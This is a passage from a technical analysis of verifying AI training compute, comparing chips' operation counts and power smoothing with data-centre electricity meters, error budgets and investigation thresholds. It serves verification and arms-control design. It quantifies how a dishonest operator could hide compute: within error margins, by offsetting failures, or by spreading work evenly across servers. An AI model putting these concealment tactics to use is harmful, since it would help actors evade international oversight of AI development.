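Operators also have an honest reason to flatten their power draw. Large training runs can make a site's demand swing by tens of megawatts. In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warned that these swings could damage turbine shafts and destabilise the grid. They describe utilities limiting how quickly demand may change and how strongly it may oscillate, for example between 0.1 and 20 hertz, a range that includes the typical training cycle. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes guidance that points towards making similar limits a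 condition of grid connection.

Operators can smooth the load by giving chips filler work whenever their activity drops. Choukse and colleagues' program, Firefly, fills the gaps with matrix multiplications. It could hold a chip at its full rated power and slowed training by less than 5 per cent. Meta's version runs all the time but does less when it detects that it is competing with the real work. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200, slows training by less than 3 per cent, and removed the training pulses from the power record of a region-scale cluster.

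The GB200 also has built-in power smoothing. Operators can set a minimum power level, limit how fast power rises and falls, and choose how long the chip stays at the minimum after work stops. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 per cent of rated power on a trace from a real training run and found that this increased energy use by 10.5 per cent. Swings of at least 20 per cent of rated power can remain, because the minimum can't be set above 90 per cent and brief peaks reach 110 per cent.

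Storage smooths the load without filler by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU, which the company also planned to offer for GB200 racks. In a training test on a GB200 rack, these power supplies cut peak demand from the grid by 30 per cent and removed most of the rapid fluctuations. The same system caps power when a job starts and runs a "power burner" when it ends, so that demand falls gradually.

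Sixty-five joules would run a 1,200-watt chip for only about 54 milliseconds, so these capacitors can't hide a meaningful amount of energy. They also may not completely flatten slow training cycles. If the chip's power dropped by 30 per cent for 0.3 seconds of every second, evening it out would take about 76 joules. *EasyRider* adds batteries to the rack and spreads millisecond power changes over 30 seconds or more.

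Choukse and colleagues say storage wastes no energy, so it should leave total energy use nearly unchanged, whereas filler increases it. A verifier who reran the declared training without the filler might find that the operator used 10 per cent more energy than the rerun and wrongly suspect hidden work.

Allowing an extra 10 per cent of electricity for filler, the computation run to smooth power draw, would let a dishonest operator hide other work. For the A100 run of 10^26 operations, an allowance of 10.5 per cent would be roughly 3 to 6 gigawatt-hours. Choukse and colleagues note that the filler could be a useful low-priority job, although saving and restoring it would delay the smoothing. It is safer to make the operator declare the filler as work, so that the verifier can inspect its code and include it in the rerun.

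Filler can also raise the on-chip count. Meta's filler runs on the tensor cores, so a hardware counter would record operations that the training didn't need. If an honest operator declared only the training, its operation count and energy total would both look too high. The verifier would also need to find out whether the counter records NVIDIA's power burner as arithmetic.

Whether the verifier can still detect the training cycle depends on where it puts the meter. Storage in a rack's power supply hides the swings from the building's meter but not from a probe between the supply and the chips, because NVIDIA's design leaves the swings inside the rack. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes storage even closer to the chips, in the form of capacitors at the server that absorb changes lasting microseconds to milliseconds. Filler changes the chip's own power draw, so moving the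 meter would not reveal the cycle. The chip's standard power readings can't replace a fast probe, since *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) says they are far too slow to capture the fastest changes.

A flat power trace is weak evidence of concealment, and a detector that looks for the training cycle could miss both honest and hidden runs. The problem may grow if developers follow Choukse and colleagues' advice to stagger work and overlap communication with computing, which would weaken the cycle in the workload itself.

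### Protecting the measurements

Most of the proposed protections come from other fields, and the evidence from AI hardware comes from cooperative tests.

| Protection | What it would help expose | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Meters owned by the verifier | False readings from the operator's sensors | Researchers have attached external meters to AI chips and servers, but not against a hostile operator |
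| Seals and tamper-evident enclosures | Opened meters, altered chips or wiring | Used in nuclear inspections; still a proposal for AI chips |
| Inspectors' cameras | Tampering; chips added or removed | Data centres already use cameras for their own security |
| Monitored entrances | Undeclared chips or fuel deliveries | Precedent in the US–Soviet START arms treaty |
| Independent heat meters | Unmetered electricity; power falsely blamed on outdoor cooling | Common for billing heat; apparently untried as a check on AI declarations |
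| Inspection of cables and generators | Second feeds and unmetered supply | Routine electrical work; apparently untried for AI verification |
| Surprise re-execution | Low-energy data; work that never ran | Energy readings agreed to 2–3 per cent between A100s in a cooperative test |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. Only four include monitoring devices outside the chip, and three include rerunning declared work.

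Seals and cameras are closer to use than hardware that can resist a determined attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates jointly monitored entrances as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would install their own cameras and point them at the chips, mainly to catch anyone removing, adding or modifying them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could fit in existing data centres within one to three years. It estimates that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and recommends having an outside team try to defeat the enclosure.

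Inspectors can't examine thousands of devices thoroughly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests an enclosure that derives its secret key from measurements of its own physical structure. Opening it would change those measurements, so the device could no longer recover the key. The protection would work even with the power off, but the paper presents the design as an idea to explore.

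If these protections leave too much doubt, the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. An electricity meter is much better suited to checking that chips are off than to measuring computation, because a chip without power has no overhead or declared work that could mask hidden computation.

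## Comparing counts with electricity across a whole facility

A meter on a data centre's electricity supply helps check the counts from its chips, but it mainly catches large discrepancies. At a 100-megawatt site, it would probably reveal 10,000 chips running with their counters switched off, but not an operator who understated every count by 2 per cent. Whether it would reveal discrepancies between these sizes depends on how well the verifier knows how much electricity everything else in the building uses.

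Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a real AI site, so a worked example has to combine measurements of single chips and servers with assumed values. Kimpson and colleagues caution that claims about what an off-chip sensor would detect remain predictions until someone takes readings from the chips and an external meter at the same time.

### Predicting the meter reading from the counts

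The verifier starts with the signed counts and works outwards to the building feed:

predicted energy = operations × energy per operation × server multiplier × PUE

The counts need a separate total for each chip model and number format. The server multiplier covers the computing equipment other than the chips.

Suppose a site declares 69,000 H100s, each averaging 5 × 10^14 fp16 operations a second, about half its peak. Re-running the work on trusted H100s gives 1.4 picojoules per operation, including the chip's overhead, so each chip draws its rated 700 watts. For peak power at specialised AI sites, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives multipliers of 1.82 for the server and 1.14 for PUE. Applying both gives about 1.45 kilowatts per H100 at the feed.

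| Step | Calculation for 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts | 69,000 chips × 5 × 10^14 per second × 2.59 million seconds | 8.9 × 10^25 operations |
| Predict the chips' energy | Operations × 1.4 picojoules | 34.8 gigawatt-hours |
| Add the other computing equipment | × 1.82 | 63.3 gigawatt-hours |
| Add cooling and the rest of the building | × 1.14 | 72.2 gigawatt-hours, or 100 megawatts on average |
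| Compare with the feed | Meter records 74.3 gigawatt-hours | 2.2 gigawatt-hours unexplained, or 3 per cent |

The energy prediction has to start from the operations that the chips executed, which can be well above the number the operator declared. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who used the declared figure would underestimate chip energy by a third and might accuse an honest operator of hiding computation.

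Baker and colleagues suggest multiplying the declared total by an allowance for repeated operations. The allowance has to be tight, because an operator who received an allowance of 1.5 but repeated nothing could hide another 5 × 10^24 operations within that run's allowance. An allowance of 1, the strictest choice, would forbid repetition. Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient, but it would suit text generation, which normally repeats nothing.

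### Errors that average out

With tens of thousands of chips, small random differences between them almost cancel out in the total. If each chip's energy per operation differs from the average by about 3 per cent, and the differences are independent, the error in the average for M chips is 3 per cent divided by the square root of M, or about 0.01 per cent for 69,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues apply the same rule to fluctuations in power, which grow only with the square root of the number of independent text-generation services.

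This benefit vanishes quickly if the chips' errors have a common cause. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two chips, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The error in the average is then:

error per chip × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ M)

If the chips' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the 3 per cent error per chip falls to 0.95 per cent across the facility, instead of the 0.01 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Adding more chips would hardly reduce it further. On a 100-megawatt site, the error would be roughly 1 megawatt instead of 11 kilowatts.

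Errors in a data centre often have common causes. The chips may run the same firmware and multiply similar data, and they share a cooling system. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput during the training of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. The verifier can also introduce a common error, since a wrong calibration affects every chip. A cheating operator deliberately pushes the errors in the same direction, so they do not average out.

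The table gives an error budget for the example site, using assumed error sizes. The 3 per cent for energy per operation is the upper end of the spread between A100s, and the figures for the server multiplier and PUE assume that the verifier has measured both on site.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect on a 100-megawatt site | Shrinks with more chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent differences between chips | 3% per chip | 0.01 megawatts | Yes |
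| Calibration of energy per operation | 3% | 3 megawatts | No |
| Server multiplier | 3% | 3 megawatts | No |
| PUE | 2% | 2 megawatts | No |
| Feed meter | 0.5% | 0.5 megawatts | No |
| All of these, if independent of each other | 4.7% | 4.7 megawatts | Hardly |
| All of these, if they fall the same way | 8.5% | 8.5 megawatts | Hardly |

The 4.7 per cent is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, because independent errors partly cancel. An operator who can influence several of the figures could push them all in one direction, so 8.5 per cent is the safer allowance. In either case, an honest operator could have a gap of 3 per cent.

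The budget is optimistic if the verifier takes its multipliers from published averages. Latif and colleagues measured a language-model run that implied a server multiplier of about 1.41 instead of 1.82. Using 1.41 would lower the prediction for the example site from 100 megawatts to 78, a change more than seven times the gap under investigation.

Re-execution matters even more, because without it the verifier would have to allow for the twofold range in energy that Kimpson and colleagues found for fp16 work on the A100. If the H100's range is as wide, the prediction could be wrong by a third in either direction.

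### What 3 megawatts could compute

If the unexplained 3 megawatts went to separate, undeclared servers, it could run about 2,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the overhead. At 40 per cent of their fp16 peak, they would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The fp8 peak is twice as high, so at the same percentage they would perform about 1.2 × 10^25.

Whether that matters depends on the training limit a rule sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals. The strictest, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is 10^24 operations, which the hidden chips would reach in about 15 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the limit at 10^25, and the other two would set it at 10^27. To hide 10^26 operations in 90 days, the operator would need about 49 megawatts,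 which is half of what the site declares and more than any plausible error in the budget.

The same electricity can power more operations on chips that the operator has declared, because the prediction already includes their overhead. Dividing 3 megawatts at the feed by 1.14 to allow for cooling leaves about 2.6 megawatts for computing equipment. An extra fp16 operation on an A100 adds as little as 0.76 picojoules when the chip is multiplying zeros, and at that rate 2.6 megawatts could power 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. At the 2.53 picojoules per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for a transformer block, the total would be about 8 × 10^24.

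### Scaling the single-chip limit to a fleet

A verifier might also multiply the limit for one chip by the number of chips. At its fp16 peak, an A100 could perform 8.1 × 10^20 operations in 30 days. If an operator could hide 1.16 times that many operations on every chip, hiding 10^26 operations would take about 107,000 A100s. By Epoch AI's multipliers, those chips would draw roughly 89 megawatts at full load, so a single large site could hold them.

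If every check and assumption behind the limit held, the operator could hide at most 0.059 of each chip's capacity and would need about 2.1 million A100s, drawing about 1.7 gigawatts. The schedule that Kimpson and colleagues ran hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity, and at that share the operator would need about 300,000 chips.

These figures are rough guides because Kimpson and colleagues give no version of their limit for many chips. They call a precise limit for a whole facility an open question.

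A feed meter also records equipment that their measurements excluded, which widens the uncertainty. By Epoch AI's multipliers, an A100 accounts for about 830 watts at the feed, so a 3 per cent error would add 25 watts to each chip's overhead range. This hurts the verifier most when its other checks are at their best. In the single-chip formula, the extra 25 watts raises the limit of 1.16 only to about 1.24, but it raises the limit of 0.059 to about 0.09, which reduces the number of A100s needed at that lower limit from 2.1 million to about 1.4 million.

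### What the meter shows when a counter fails

The table shows five kinds of counter failure at the example site. It assumes the verifier has the error budget above and that, unless stated otherwise, all the chips are on the metered supply. "Server meters" are meters on the outlets that feed each server.

| Failure | Example | At the building feed | At server meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small undercount | Every counter reads 2% low, omitting 1.8 × 10^24 operations a month | 2 megawatts above the prediction, within the error | Within the error, since every server is off by the same proportion |
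| Block of counters switched off | 5,000 chips report nothing | About 7 megawatts above the prediction: suspicious but inconclusive | Busy servers with a count of zero: obvious |
| Unregistered chips | 5,000 extra H100s | About 7 megawatts above the prediction; nothing if they have an unmetered supply | Registered servers match their counts, but the feed records more than they and the cooling can explain |
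| Misreported format | int8 work counted as fp16, which halves the count | Little change: an A100 multiplying zeros draws about 240 watts in int8 and 270 in fp16 | Little change |
| Counts invented for idle chips | 5,000 idle chips report normal work | About 4 megawatts below the prediction: inconclusive | Idle servers with high counts: obvious |

The figure for idle chips comes from the server that Latif and colleagues measured, which drew 7.92 kilowatts when training and 1.86 when idle. The difference is about 0.76 kilowatts for each of its eight chips, or 0.86 at the feed.

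Failures can also cancel each other out. If the operator ran 5,000 unregistered H100s and invented counts for another 5,000 that sat idle, the unregistered chips would put the feed about 7.3 megawatts above the prediction, and the invented counts would offset about 4.3 of that. The feed would then be only 3 per cent above the prediction, and the operator could close the gap by inventing counts for somewhat more idle chips.

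### One building meter or thousands of server meters

Server meters prevent this cancellation because each server's electricity use is checked against its own count. The example site has 8,625 servers with eight chips each. If the operator runs 2,000 chips with their counters off, the building draws about 3 per cent more power than predicted. But each of the 250 servers holding those chips draws about four times what an idle server should, a difference that even a poor meter would detect.

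Server meters help much less if the operator spreads the hidden work evenly, so that each server draws 3 per cent too much. Measuring at the server removes the error from PUE, but the errors in energy per operation and the server multiplier remain. With a server meter accurate to 1 per cent, the combined error falls only from 4.7 per cent to about 4.4 per cent.

A building meter has another weakness when some chips are busy and others are idle. Suppose half of a site's A100s are fully busy with declared fp16 work and the other half are declared idle. With a meter on each chip, the busy chips have no time for hidden work, and each idle chip could hide 0.26 of its capacity, an average of 0.13 across the site. With one meter for the building, the busy chips' unused energy allowance can cover hidden work on the idle chips, and the limit rises to 1.00.

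The calculation adds up the single-chip formula for identical chips and leaves out the building's other equipment, so it does not answer the question that Kimpson and colleagues leave open. It shows how much an operator might gain from the choice of meter. A verifier with one building meter could offset some of that gain by asking the operator to declare the work done in each server and spot-checking a few servers with portable meters.

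Metering works best at both levels. Server meters check each count, and a meter on the feed shows whether electricity is going anywhere the server meters don't cover. If installing thousands of meters takes years, it would be sensible to meter the feed and the main switchboards first, then add sealed meters to a random sample of racks that the operator can't know in advance.

### Whether a large load identifies an AI site

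Electricity records are prominent in proposals for international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs special infrastructure, such as large transmission lines. It also argues that states can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

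Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical. In their July 2026 taxonomy, they conclude that a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but cannot tell from it that the site is an AI facility. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses can have similar loads. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

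The problem gets worse at smaller sizes. A 1-megawatt load could be a supermarket or a cold store, and the United States alone has millions of customers with loads of around 100 kilowatts.

This finding applies to the search for hidden sites, where the verifier knows only the size of a building's electrical load, not what is inside. At a declared site, the verifier already has the address, the list of chips and their operation counts, so it doesn't have to work out what the building is for. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves include off-chip power measurements among the checks they would use inside monitored facilities.

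Their scepticism still applies to the unexplained part of a declared site's electricity. A gap of 3 megawatts could come from AI chips, another tenant's servers, a cryptocurrency mine or a failing chiller, and its size alone does not show which. An operator might also find it safer to hide 2,000 H100s inside a declared 100-megawatt site than in a separate building, because the building would be its own utility customer.

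### Investigating a mismatch

A mismatch between the counts and the electricity use is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Similarly, when the International Atomic Energy Agency gets an ambiguous result at a nuclear facility, it often responds by having the physical inventory taken again, which it describes as time-consuming and costly. At a data centre, the equivalent would be to count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, and trace every cable from the switchboards.

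Baker and colleagues set out a sequence of responses to ambiguous findings, from the least to the most disruptive:

1. Ask the operator for an explanation. Arms-control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts for this purpose.
2. Concentrate checks on the suspect site, for instance by re-running more of its declared work or interviewing more of its staff.
3. Allow more intrusive checks than usual. The verifier's software might report details instead of only a yes or no, and as a last step inspectors might read the operator's code.
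4. In extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

The first step could resolve many electricity mismatches. The operator's logs might show a heatwave, a test of the backup cooling or a delivery of new servers not yet entered in the register. The verifier could then check the explanation against the weather record and the server meters.

The size of the gap that triggers this process should depend on how many false alarms the investigators can follow up. Suppose they compare counts with electricity every month at 50 sites like the one in the example, or 600 times a year. If gaps at honest sites follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.7 per cent, a threshold of two standard deviations (9.4 per cent) would flag about 14 honest results a year, and a threshold of three (about 14 per cent) would flag fewer than one. But the higher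 threshold would let an operator use 14 megawatts unnoticed, enough for about 9,400 H100s to perform 2.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

More meters mean more opportunities for false alarms. Monthly comparisons for 8,625 servers at a site come to 103,500 a year, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the error is 5 per cent per server, reducing that to ten a year would require an alarm threshold of about a 19 per cent discrepancy. This would still catch a server working with its counter off, but would miss hidden work spread evenly across the site.

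These calculations assume that the errors in each comparison are independent, but a site whose cooling estimate is wrong would set off the alarm every month. A verifier can remove this kind of lasting error by recording the ratio of metered to predicted energy during an inspection and looking for later changes. This works only if the operator is honest during the inspection, and the reference recordings for Kimpson's signature check also depend on the operator's honesty when they are made.

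Kimpson's remedy of testing the monitor on work that should set it off could be adapted to a whole site. The verifier might ask the operator to run several hundred servers and leave their counts out of the total. The verifier would then check whether the comparison detects them. If it doesn't, the alarm threshold is too high or the error is larger than the verifier thought.

Requiring several suspicious results in a row can reduce false alarms from random errors. In Kimpson's single-chip experiment, rules requiring anywhere from two suspicious windows out of three to five out of five still caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. This would not remove a constant error in a site's PUE, because that error would affect every month equally.

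An operator who knows the alarm level can stay just below it indefinitely. A verifier should therefore judge each month separately and also keep a running total of each site's gaps. Over a year, a gap of 3 per cent a month at the example site adds up to 26 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 2.5 × 10^25 operations on 2,000 hidden H100s. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter operators from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one.
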